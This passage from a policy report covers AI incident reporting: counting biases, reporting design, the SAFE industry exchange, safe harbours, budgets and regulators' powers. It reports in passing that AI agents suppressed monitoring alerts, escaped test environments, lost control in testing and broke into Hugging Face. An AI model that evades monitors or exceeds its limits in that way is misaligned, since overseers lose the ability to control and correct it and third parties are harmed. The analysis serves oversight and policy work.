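| AI becomes safer but much more popular | 400 million | 5 | 10% | 200 |

The count alone doesn't show which of these cases has occurred. In the last one, each use is half as dangerous, but the number of people harmed has still doubled, from 1,000 to 2,000. A government planning help for victims would care about the total, while an engineer would want the rate of harm per use.

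The share of harms that the press reports can also rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest in AI increases reporting, while failures that become routine get less coverage, and that the second effect is probably much stronger. The most recent counts are also incomplete because editors keep adding older incidents. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* says that even figures for past years change.

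Researchers can correct for some of this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines AIID data with estimates of use, reporting delays and public attention (measured by Google searches). Its estimates of use are good for self-driving cars, because operators report their mileage in California. For deepfakes, it relies on how many programmers have bookmarked the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is a much weaker guide to how many fakes people make.

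Mengesha and colleagues compare the trend in harm with the trend in use. If harm grows faster than use, each use is becoming more dangerous. They leave a case unclassified when the evidence can't support even a rough estimate. Comparing trends is better than ranking risks by the number of entries, but it works only if reporting bias stays fairly stable from one period to the next.

A rising count of incidents can be useful even when the rate is unknown. It can reveal a new kind of failure, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The reports can also give investigators cases to examine and, if they are true, set a minimum for the harm that has occurred.

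### Records that governments keep

Official records could fill some of these gaps, but in the United States and the EU they are scattered. US agencies publish reports about automated cars and medical devices, and California will publish only anonymised summaries of the incidents that frontier developers report. Mengesha and colleagues note that serious incident reports in the EU go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit reports directly to its monitor, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

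In a 2024 paper, CSET warned that separate state or sector systems would probably produce data too inconsistent to combine. It recommended a common national framework for all kinds of AI incidents, with reports from companies and the public.

In June 2026 McGregor, the AIID's founder, advised governments to begin with only AI security incidents. Companies are less likely to resist security reports than records of harm, which injured people can use in lawsuits. McGregor suggests adding other incidents once governments can handle them.

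A database of security incidents is probably the easiest way to start, but it would leave out many of the people AI harms. It would include the Hugging Face break-in but not the hospital chatbot's wrong doses or a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match. McGregor therefore wants governments to label the data "AI security-incident data". Without that label, a legislator who found no wrong doses in the database might conclude that chatbots don't give them.

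## Design choices for an AI reporting system

A government that wants better records than the news can provide has to decide who should report, what they should report and what will happen to them if they do. Wei and Heim, who studied nine US industries, including pesticides, dams and railways, divide the problem into seven choices:

| Choice | Options | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone to account | People say less when the reader can punish them |
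| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users or the public, to a regulator or another body | More reporters catch more incidents but send more duplicates |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | One event can be all three, but each needs different handling |
| How far the danger got | Hazards, exposure to them, near misses or harm | Earlier warnings bring more false alarms |
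| Compulsion | Mandatory or voluntary | A law can compel a report more easily than a frank one |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Nobody can put questions to an anonymous reporter |
| Follow-up | Sharing, publication, audit or enforcement | Tough follow-up can discourage the next report |

These choices constrain one another, and the choice between learning and accountability largely determines the others. Wei and Heim did not examine whether reporting is cost-effective compared with other ways of making AI safer, so their study is more useful for designing a reporting system than for deciding whether to build one.

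### Who reports, and what kind of incident

People tend to report a problem to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had trouble with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A nurse who notices that a hospital chatbot has recommended the wrong dose will therefore probably tell the hospital or the chatbot's supplier. The company that trained the underlying model could easily never hear about the fault, even if no one else can fix it. A law could require each company to pass serious reports on to its own suppliers.

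Reports about pesticides in the United States come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, among others. Drawing on many sources catches more incidents, but people may not know where to send a report. The US Coast Guard solves this for spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea with a single National Response Center, which forwards each report to the right agency. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a 2023 government count found 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlapped.

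With a single entry point, reporters also wouldn't have to decide whether an event concerns safety, security or rights. The officials who receive the report would still need to decide, because publishing an unfixed security flaw can help attackers, while publishing a dosing error mostly helps patients. Rights are the least familiar category, because most of the systems that Wei and Heim studied do not take reports about both safety and rights. An AI reporting system that accepted both could record a wrongful arrest as well as a break-in, but its staff would need to understand both kinds of incident.

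### Mandatory or voluntary reports

The best evidence for mandatory reporting comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that when US states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. This is probably because companies have more reason to prevent breaches they must report.

Kesari also found that a law's wording affects its results. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the intruder had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. California's rule has a similar gap, because the theft of an AI model counts only if someone is hurt.

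Vague reporting duties can be almost as bad as loopholes. When US road safety rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the faults the regulator had identified.

Voluntary reporting can capture events that no list of reportable incidents anticipates, but companies with the most serious incidents can choose not to report them. Competition makes this more likely in AI, because a company that reports its failures may look more dangerous than a rival that doesn't. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for CSET, concludes that no single kind of reporting is enough. It proposes combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports of events the mandatory rules don't cover, and "citizen" reports from the public,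 journalists and watchdogs.

Gailmard and colleagues favour a similar division, with mandatory reporting only for a few severe and clearly defined events. This seems right for AI because it requires companies to report the events where silence would do the most damage, and a company that isn't sure whether a lesser event qualifies can still report it voluntarily.

### Whether to include near misses

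Harmless incidents greatly outnumber harmful ones in medicine, though estimates of the ratio vary widely. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents hurt nobody, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A system that recorded only harm would have missed about four-fifths of these reports. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful incidents. The hospital study probably undercounts harmless incidents, because staff have less reason to report them.

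The ratio of near misses to harms affects how early officials learn of a fault. Suppose a fault harms one person a year and causes 300 near misses, of which people report 5%. Officials would receive about 15 reports a year, or one every three and a half weeks, and could well find the fault before it hurt anyone. If there were only four or five near misses for each harm, they would wait four to five years, on average, for a report at the same reporting rate. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI, and it must differ between a chatbot that gives advice and an agent that makes payments.

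GovAI recommends compulsory reporting of near misses. Such reporting is voluntary in most industries, and safety researchers broadly agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. The main objection to making it compulsory is the volume of reports. In Anthropic's search of old transcripts, a simple filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which contained only four serious incidents. A near-miss rule as broad as that filter would produce more reports than officials could handle.

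Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, points out that US laboratories must report a genetically engineered organism's escape from containment within 24 hours, even if it came nowhere near making anyone ill. A similarly narrow rule for AI could make every agent's escape from its test environment a reportable incident, whether or not harm follows, because the agent has already broken a limit.

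Attempts that a monitor blocked may be very common, so developers could report them as monthly totals, along with the number of runs, and describe only the unusual ones in detail. Officials could then track the rate without reading thousands of nearly identical accounts.

### A regulator or a separate body

A regulator can investigate a report and order a correction, but companies will be careful about what they tell it. Wei and Heim note that regulators also sometimes avoid asking for reports that could reflect badly on their own work. A body without power to punish avoids both problems, but it has to persuade someone else to act.

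NASA's success with confidential reports from pilots supports having a separate body receive reports, but trust in that body isn't enough to make a system succeed. NASA also runs a close copy of the pilots' system for US railways, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined it by 2022. Some companies withdrew after joining because they thought it was ineffective. The companies vary greatly in size, so those 23 may employ more than 3% of railway workers, but the contrast with aviation is still striking.

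Aviation had other advantages that AI lacks. Regulators involved the industry early in the design, and labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, whereas AI companies have almost no unions. In the United States, NIST could take NASA's role, since it doesn't regulate AI companies. Bills in Congress in 2024 proposed establishing or exploring voluntary AI reporting at NIST.

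Industry has proposed running a reporting system itself. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any AI system that enters someone else's computers without permission, leaks confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

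Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* that the alliance began as an Nvidia initiative and moved in September to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the foundation promises that no single company or part of the industry would control the exchange's findings.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, objects in CircleID that no public body has a role in running SAFE. Accascina argues that whoever operates the exchange will shape what counts as an incident and which lessons others hear about, and regards this as governance even if nobody calls it that. Accascina compares it to the coordination of the internet's names and addresses, which private organisations took over after 1998. Their international legitimacy wasn't settled until 2016. Accascina doesn't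 want the United Nations to run SAFE, but wants bodies such as the OECD to help design its categories and spread its lessons.

The exchange also lacks OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose agents caused its best-known cases. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that neither is a member of the alliance. Both are part of an earlier agreement with Google, Meta and others to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the companies had used that agreement. An exchange without a public partner therefore risks having the wrong members or producing no visible results.

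### Confidential reports and public lessons

Confidentiality encourages people to report incidents, and Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that it also affects which kinds they report. Full anonymity gives more protection, but it prevents investigators from asking follow-up questions, and some people still fear being identified. Anonymity makes most sense for employees reporting their employer. A company filing a mandatory report does not need it, since officials have to know whose system failed.

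Deciding what to publish is harder. Other developers, customers and victims need to know about a failure, and a regulator that keeps everything secret can hide its own inaction. Under the SAFE draft, a member would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". That exception could cover almost any incident that leads to a lawsuit.

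Accascina proposes a simpler default of "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions would be narrow, documented and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but would not have the final say on publication. For a security flaw, publication might wait until a fix is released. For the hospital chatbot, there would be little reason to wait, because hospitals can protect patients from the unit mix-up as soon as they hear about it.

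There are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which one a lesson describes. If people could get hurt, embarrassing a company does less harm than leaving out details that others need.

### When a candid report becomes evidence

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI shows why companies worry about disclosing problems candidly. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied partly on OpenAI's own publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published.

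Reports of near misses can be especially damaging in court because they are evidence of earlier warnings, which a lawyer needs to prove that a company could have foreseen an attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

But California's lawsuit against OpenAI also gives companies a reason to disclose more. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safety practices. A company that responded by publishing less would have fewer of its own words quoted against it, but would be more exposed to that accusation.

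California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, though the court could count differently. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and an order to change OpenAI's practices, which could cost far more.

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used against the reporter, within limits. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Survey answers are weak evidence of behaviour, but fear of liability comes up repeatedly in research on why people don't report. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also write less down, which leaves less evidence.

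Full immunity for suppliers that report incidents would go too far. Suppose the chatbot's supplier ignores three warnings about pounds and kilograms, a child's kidneys fail, and the supplier reports this promptly and honestly. If the report protected the supplier from all claims, the child's family could not get compensation from it for its negligence, and it would have little reason to act on a fourth warning.

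Several intermediate rules would give companies some protection without abandoning victims:

| Rule | What the company gains | What the victim keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the report, but not the facts in it | Nobody can use the report against it in court | The right to sue, with logs and witnesses as evidence | A lawyer who has read the report knows where to look |
| Also protect evidence that others find through the report | Much stronger protection | Only what the victim can find independently | A company could report a fact in order to bury it |
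| Reduce fines for prompt, complete reports | A smaller penalty | Full compensation | It does nothing about private lawsuits |
| Withdraw protection for gross negligence | Protection for honest mistakes | Claims over reckless conduct | The company can't be sure beforehand that it qualifies |
| Return a deposit to companies that report in good faith | Its own money back | All existing rights | A rich company may prefer to lose the deposit |

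If a family sued an AI supplier under a rule that protects only the incident report, their lawyer could not show a jury the supplier's admission in the report that its engineers had known about the fault since March. But the lawyer could still demand the engineers' emails from March and question the engineers under oath. The rule therefore works only if the supplier has to keep its emails and logs. Otherwise, a company could file a protected report and then delete the unprotected evidence.

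*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages. It also recommends liability protection if governments make reporting part of a broader set of rules. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which is prudent because Congress or a state could let a pilot lapse more easily than it could repeal a permanent safe harbour.

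The most defensible combination is probably to protect the report but not the facts in it, reduce fines for companies that report fully, and withdraw both benefits from any company that leaves out something important. Cruise would not have qualified, because its crash reports omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Protecting a company's report to a government office also wouldn't protect its public statements, so California could still have sued OpenAI for misleading people.

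The law can require a report with a date and a short description, but regulators can't easily tell whether engineers have explained everything they know. Protecting companies that report is a way of getting that explanation, though some might object that it rewards them for obeying a mandatory rule.

SAFE offers members no formal safe harbour, and a private exchange couldn't stop a court from demanding a report anyway. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but that was three months before California sued.

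SAFE's backers compare it to NASA's reporting system for pilots, and another Nvidia executive likened the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. In aviation, pilots' reports go to NASA, while flight recorders go separately to accident investigators. SAFE would ask companies to preserve prompts, commands and credentials from incidents that may have harmed someone else, and would offer them much less in return than pilots get.

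### Four proposals compared

The hybrid system from CSET, Ortega's regime, SAFE and GovAI's recommendations differ most in what they cover and who can make a company fix a fault:

| | Dixon and Frase | Ortega | SAFE | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people report | Incidents listed in law, plus voluntary and public reports | Events that weaken a developer's safety claims about national security | Break-ins, leaks and some near misses involving AI systems | Incidents and near misses, including in training and testing |
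| Compulsory? | Partly | Yes | Only for members, who choose to join | Yes |
| Who receives reports | An independent body, such as a government agency | A government agency | An exchange built around its participants | Authorities under state and EU rules |
| Who gets faults fixed | An investigation board recommends changes | The agency orders changes | The exchange recommends changes, and members report progress within 90 days | Developers must plan changes, and someone checks them |

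Only the hybrid system would clearly cover the hospital chatbot's wrong dose. Dixon and Frase's national framework would set minimum requirements that each agency could adapt, so that a health regulator could ask for a patient's weight and a transport regulator for a vehicle's speed. The framework is broad, but it leaves the list of reportable incidents and the details of the form to later work. Its working description of an AI incident also requires harm, so near misses would need a separate rule.

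Ortega defines a reportable incident as an event that weakens a developer's "national security case", a structured argument, written before a model's release, that the model doesn't pose unacceptable risks. The case might claim, for example, that the model can't help an amateur attack the electricity grid. If the developer later found someone using the model for such an attack, the claim would be weaker, and the developer would have 24 hours to report the event. The government could then help contain the danger, investigate with direct access to the model, and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

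This approach makes developers decide much of what counts as an incident before anything goes wrong. But as Ortega admits, it also rewards them for claiming as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests that officials review each safety case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Officials would still have to decide how much evidence would "weaken" a claim, which Ortega leaves open.

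Ortega's regime also begins only when the public gets access to a model, although Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too. It would not have covered the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. SAFE and GovAI, both writing after the break-in, address incidents involving unreleased models. The SAFE draft adds that an agent's belief that its target was simulated "does not remove the duty to report" the incident.

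Members of SAFE would have four business days to file a confidential first report, and 72 hours to warn customers whose data may have been exposed. Four business days can mean six calendar days, twice the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. A six-day wait is acceptable for an exchange that studies recurring failures, but too long for one that people rely on for urgent warnings.

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends fixing existing laws instead of starting again. Two of its seven recommendations concern near misses and safe harbours. The other five are to cover training, evaluation and internal use; require independent investigations of serious events; specify which data developers must keep; make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it; and ensure that developers fix faults and share the lessons. The tracing recommendation deserves more attention than it gets, because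 a victim who can't tell whose agent broke in doesn't know whom to warn, and the developer may not know there is anything to report.

For frontier developers, GovAI's approach is the strongest because it combines a legal duty with follow-up and starts before a model's release. SAFE could add technical lessons that a government office might be slow to produce, such as tests and detection rules that other companies can run. But SAFE should not replace a legal duty, since a company can avoid its obligations by not joining. Neither would do much for people harmed by ordinary AI products, who would still need something like the hybrid system.

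### Open models and small deployers

Rules for frontier developers apply to a few companies, but by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, according to Matias and Zhang. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can run on their own machines could power a worm, a self-spreading program, that could change its strategy as it moved between computers. The developers of those models would have no way to observe this.

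Someone else in the supply chain would have to report such failures. Ortega leaves open models for future research but suggests that the company hosting one could be responsible for reporting. That would work for a cloud service that runs the model for customers, but not for a hospital that has downloaded it onto its own computers. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend across the whole chain and to depend on how risky each agent is. An agent that can move money would then face stricter rules than one that summarises documents, even if both run on the same small model.

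A small clinic can't investigate a model the way OpenAI can. It could reasonably be required to report a death or serious injury, name the model and version, and keep the log, while the supplier or a public body looks for the cause. This resembles the lighter duties that US hospitals have for medical devices. For lesser events, a short voluntary form would probably bring in more reports than a long compulsory one. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

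Faults are also harder to correct in open models. Officials can ask the supplier of a commercial chatbot to send every customer an update. The original developer of an open model may publish a better version, but nobody can make users install it or even find out who they are. The websites that distribute such models could put a warning on the download page, which would reach new users but few existing ones.

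People who misuse an open model on purpose will not report themselves. If someone releases a worm like the one in Toronto, officials will have to learn about it from the owners of infected computers, but most American companies still have no duty to tell CISA about a cyberattack.

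## Money, staff and legal powers

A government that wants to test AI systems, receive incident reports and investigate failures needs several kinds of staff. Someone has to read the reports, and few people who are good at testing models would want to do that full-time. The budgets that officials have published so far pay mainly for testers.

### What the money pays for

Testing requires engineers to build and run the evaluations, and experts in the fields where the model might be dangerous. An engineer can automate a thousand questions about viruses, but a biologist has to judge whether the answers would help someone make one. Testing agents on tasks that take hours also uses a lot of computing power. If the results are classified, the staff need security clearances, as well as rooms and computers that outsiders can't access.

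A reporting office needs staff to sort incoming reports, remove duplicates and spot the urgent ones. It needs investigators for the serious cases, and lawyers to work out what information the office may demand, keep secret or publish. It also needs engineers to maintain the database, and someone to write up the lessons so that non-specialists, such as hospital managers, can understand them.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests an extra $16 million and 34 new posts for CAISSI, then called CAISI, for the year to September 2027. The posts include five AI evaluation scientists, two specialists in offensive hacking and two physical scientists. The unusually detailed breakdown allocates about $5.1 million, or a third of the increase, to pay and benefits. The largest other items are research contracts ($3.0 million), outside services ($2.1 million), communications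 and utilities ($1.9 million) and equipment ($1.8 million).

None of the 34 job titles is for an investigator, a lawyer or someone to handle incoming reports. That is reasonable because no law requires the centre to collect incident reports, but it would need such staff if Congress gave it that job.

NIST expects the extra money to double the number of test reports that CAISSI publishes in 2027, from four to eight. That is $4 million per additional report, although the money would also pay for research and unpublished tests.

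Investigations can need expensive computing too. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to study the Hugging Face break-in. That amount is more than the combined salaries of two of the senior scientists NIST wants to hire.

### Budgets compared

The figures below cover different years and different work, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Body | Money | Staff | What the figures cover |
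|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (about $89 million) | More than 100 technical staff in 2025–26 | Testing, research and grants |
| CAISSI | $11 million in fiscal 2026, with $27 million requested for 2027 | Part of NIST's 93 AI posts in 2026 | Testing and guidance |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million to set it up in 2024 | More than 125 in 2025 | Supervision, but also support for AI research and industry |
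| NTSB | $140 million in fiscal 2024 | About 430 | Investigations in aviation and other transport |
| ASRS | About $2 million a year in the late 1990s | A small team of analysts | Confidential reports, then about 30,000 a year |
| FDA | About $37 million a year before the 2026 merger | Not included | Running seven databases, without the scientists who review the reports |

CAISI's total budget for fiscal 2026 was less than a third of what the FDA had been spending each year to run its databases. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote in April that Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for the centre. NIST gives the centre's base budget as $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the 2027 request at $28 million, slightly more than the formal submission. Congress was still working on the figure in June.

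The same request would cut NIST's biotechnology budget by 35%, to $38 million. CAISI tests models for biological threats, so it could have more testers but fewer NIST colleagues with expertise in biology.

UK AISI has about eight times CAISSI's 2026 budget. It also has priority access to national public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its parent department, DSIT, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), or about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement gives a single sum rather than an annual one, so it can't simply be added to the £66 million.

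American legislators have proposed a much larger federal centre. The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated 2 June, would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. The money would have to cover testing, incident reporting and the licensing of independent auditors.

Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, and Congress must still vote the money each year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill from April, would establish the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations". In June the House science committee advanced a separate bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

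The cost of handling a report depends mostly on what the office does with it. In the late 1990s, ASRS spent less than $70 per report. In 2024, CISA estimated that its proposed CIRCIA rule on cyberattacks would cost industry $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion over 11 years. It expected about 210,000 reports in that time, so the government would spend roughly $5,700 on each.

Inflation explains very little of that gap. NASA's analysts read accounts, phone some of the pilots and send out warnings. CISA would have to build new systems, tell hundreds of thousands of organisations about their duties and pursue the ones that don't report. An AI office that enforced mandatory reporting should expect costs closer to CISA's.

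### An illustrative staffing estimate

Suppose an AI incident office receives 20,000 reports a year. Staff spend half an hour sorting each one, then 40 hours following up 5% of them. These numbers are invented, but they show which assumptions matter:

- Sorting takes 20,000 × 0.5 = 10,000 hours.
- Follow-up takes 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 hours.
- The total is 50,000 hours, or about 31 full-time staff at 1,600 working hours a year each.

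If each person earned $143,913, the salary NIST budgets for most of its new specialists, and received benefits at the rate in NIST's request, they would cost about $197,000 a year. The 31 staff would cost about $6.2 million a year, excluding managers, lawyers, offices and computers.

Now suppose the government adds near misses and the number of reports rises tenfold:

| Assumption | Follow-ups | Hours | Staff | Staff cost |
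|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 reports, 5% followed up | 1,000 | 50,000 | 31 | $6.2 million |
| 200,000 reports, 5% followed up | 10,000 | 500,000 | 313 | $62 million |
| 200,000 reports, but still only 1,000 followed up | 1,000 | 140,000 | 88 | $17 million |
| The same, with software cutting sorting to five minutes | 1,000 | 57,000 | 35 | $7 million |

At the same follow-up rate, the office would need ten times as many staff, who alone would cost more than five times CAISSI's 2026 budget. But four-fifths of the work is follow-up, and the office can choose how much of that to do. Most near misses will resemble earlier ones, so investigating 5% of them would be wasteful.

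At that volume, the office would probably have to use some software, as in the last row. But software can miss serious cases, as it did when Anthropic searched its own records, so the office could have people read a random sample of the reports the software dismissed. Reading 2,000 reports at half an hour each would take 1,000 hours, less than one person's working year.

Forty hours is also far too short for the worst cases. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took about 144 hours at OpenAI alone (three people for six days, assuming eight-hour days), not counting the time spent writing the report. If ten cases a year took 2,000 hours each, the office would need another 12 or 13 people.

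A programme limited to frontier developers would receive far fewer than 20,000 reports and might need only a handful of intake staff. One that also accepted reports about hospital chatbots could receive many more, and would need doctors as well as engineers.

### Hiring and keeping staff

NIST has budgeted salaries of $143,913 a year for most of its new specialists and $169,279 for the more senior ones. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much, largely in shares. NIST has budgeted for only 25 staff-years of work from the 34 posts in the first year, so it evidently doesn't expect to fill them quickly.

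The Great American AI Act draft would let the centre pay staff more than the normal federal pay scales allow, up to the vice president's salary of a little under $300,000. It would also remove a limit of 15 on the technical experts that NIST can hire under a similar rule. This would help recruitment, though a laboratory could still offer much more.

Some people accept lower pay for public work. UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute describes itself as a startup inside government. It can offer researchers early access to models from several rival companies, which no single laboratory can do.

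A change of government can also disrupt a programme. In July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to disband DSIT, the department that housed UK AISI. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warning that such a reorganisation takes a year, or "three generations of frontier AI models". The extra £120 million came three months later, so the institute hasn't lost political support, but a researcher with another job offer might have left in the meantime.

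CISA, which is supposed to receive the CIRCIA reports, is in a worse position. MeriTalk reports that the agency has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025 and that the administration's 2027 budget would cut its funding by another $707 million.

### Access, conflicts of interest and secrecy

A larger budget doesn't give testers the right to see a model. UK AISI has access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers, and more money wouldn't restore that access if a developer withdrew. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's testing before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, she asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. More testers might have predicted the problem, but only someone with power over the company could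 have made it fix Grok.

Staff who come from AI companies have knowledge that a programme needs, but some own shares in a company they will be testing, and some may hope to go back. A government can require them to sell the shares, keep them off tests of their former employer's models and make them wait before returning. Each rule makes recruitment harder, and a ban on hiring from AI companies would exclude many of the best candidates. The first two rules seem the minimum. A long waiting period is harder to justify for junior staff than for the people who sign off the results.

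A testing body can also have a conflict of interest even if none of its staff do. NIST says in its request that the extra money for CAISI will promote the "global adoption of American AI" and help the country dominate foreign competitors. An official with that goal has a reason to publish a Chinese model's weaknesses and keep quiet about an American one's. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem too, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

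Incident reports are dangerous to store because a good one explains how a safeguard failed. A collection of them would show attackers how to defeat AI systems' safeguards, which would make the office holding it a target. Even a government's cybersecurity specialists can't guarantee that reports will stay secret. In January 2024 intruders broke into a system at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that held chemical plants' security assessments. The Great American AI Act draft would limit access to staff who need a particular report for their work. An office could also keep the technical details on a separate network and delete them once developers had fixed the fault. The rest of the record, such as the date, the harm and the type of cause, could stay in a database that other agencies can search.

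### Which powers each task needs

Testers need access to the model. A reporting office needs a law that requires companies to report incidents and gives some protection to people who report them. Investigators need the power to demand records, question witnesses and sometimes enter buildings. It may take a binding order to make a company correct a fault.

The bodies that deal with AI have few of these powers. Two transport agencies are included here for comparison:

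| Body | Demand records | Enter premises | Protect those who report | Order a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | No | No | It can't offer immunity | No |
| UK AISI | No | No | It can't offer immunity | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Not under the rules for general-purpose models | EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Only the reports that SB 53 requires | No | State law protects certain employees | No, but the attorney general can sue |
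| NTSB | Yes | Yes | Courts can't use its final reports in claims for damages | No |
| NHTSA | Yes | Yes | Federal law protects car industry employees | Yes, for safety defects |

The NTSB does well without the power to order a fix, partly because the FAA has that power. CAISI and UK AISI have no partner regulator with that power for most AI systems. If either found that a chatbot used in hospitals confused pounds with kilograms, it could tell the supplier and publish a warning, but it would have to rely on a medical regulator to stop hospitals using the chatbot.

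A body without enforcement powers can't promise immunity on its own. NASA can protect pilots who report incidents because the FAA, which would otherwise punish them, agreed not to use their reports against them. If CAISI ran a confidential system for AI companies, the promise would have to come from everyone who could sue or fine those companies, including state attorneys general, and only Congress could bind all of these enforcers.

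A power to enter premises probably matters less for AI than for aviation. Most of the evidence is on servers, which may belong to a cloud provider in another country, so an inspector might find little of it at the developer's office. A power to make the company preserve its logs and the model would be more useful. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model, but the EU wrote the AI Act's evaluation rules for checking compliance and systemic risks rather than for reconstructing an accident.

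Britain's gap is the widest of the three, given how good its testers are. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in March 2026 an MP asked the government how UK AISI receives systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. The institute can't compel the owner of a power station to tell it anything. Requiring owners to report incidents to a regulator, and giving UK AISI the right to see the reports, would solve this without making the institute a regulator, which would put its agreements with developers at risk.

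The Great American AI Act draft would similarly separate testing from punishment. The centre would receive incident reports and audits, while the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general would sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. When companies share information with the centre, the draft would bar every level of government from using it to regulate the activity it concerns, which gives companies a strong incentive to share. But another clause would have the centre refer problems in audits for enforcement, so Congress would need to specify which information the ban covers. Otherwise a company could argue that no regulator may use a document once the company has given it to the centre.

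### Taxes, fees and industry money

Taxpayers fund the NTSB, UK AISI and CAISI. This gives the companies they examine no control over their budgets, but leaves them vulnerable to politicians who lose interest or want to please the industry. It also means the public pays to examine the products of some of the richest companies in the world.

Many other regulators charge the companies they supervise. The NRC has to recover nearly all of its budget from fees, and the FDA gets almost half of its budget from them. The European Commission charges the largest online platforms a levy of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to pay for their supervision. In 2025, Meta and TikTok persuaded an EU court that the Commission had set out the calculation in the wrong kind of legal act.

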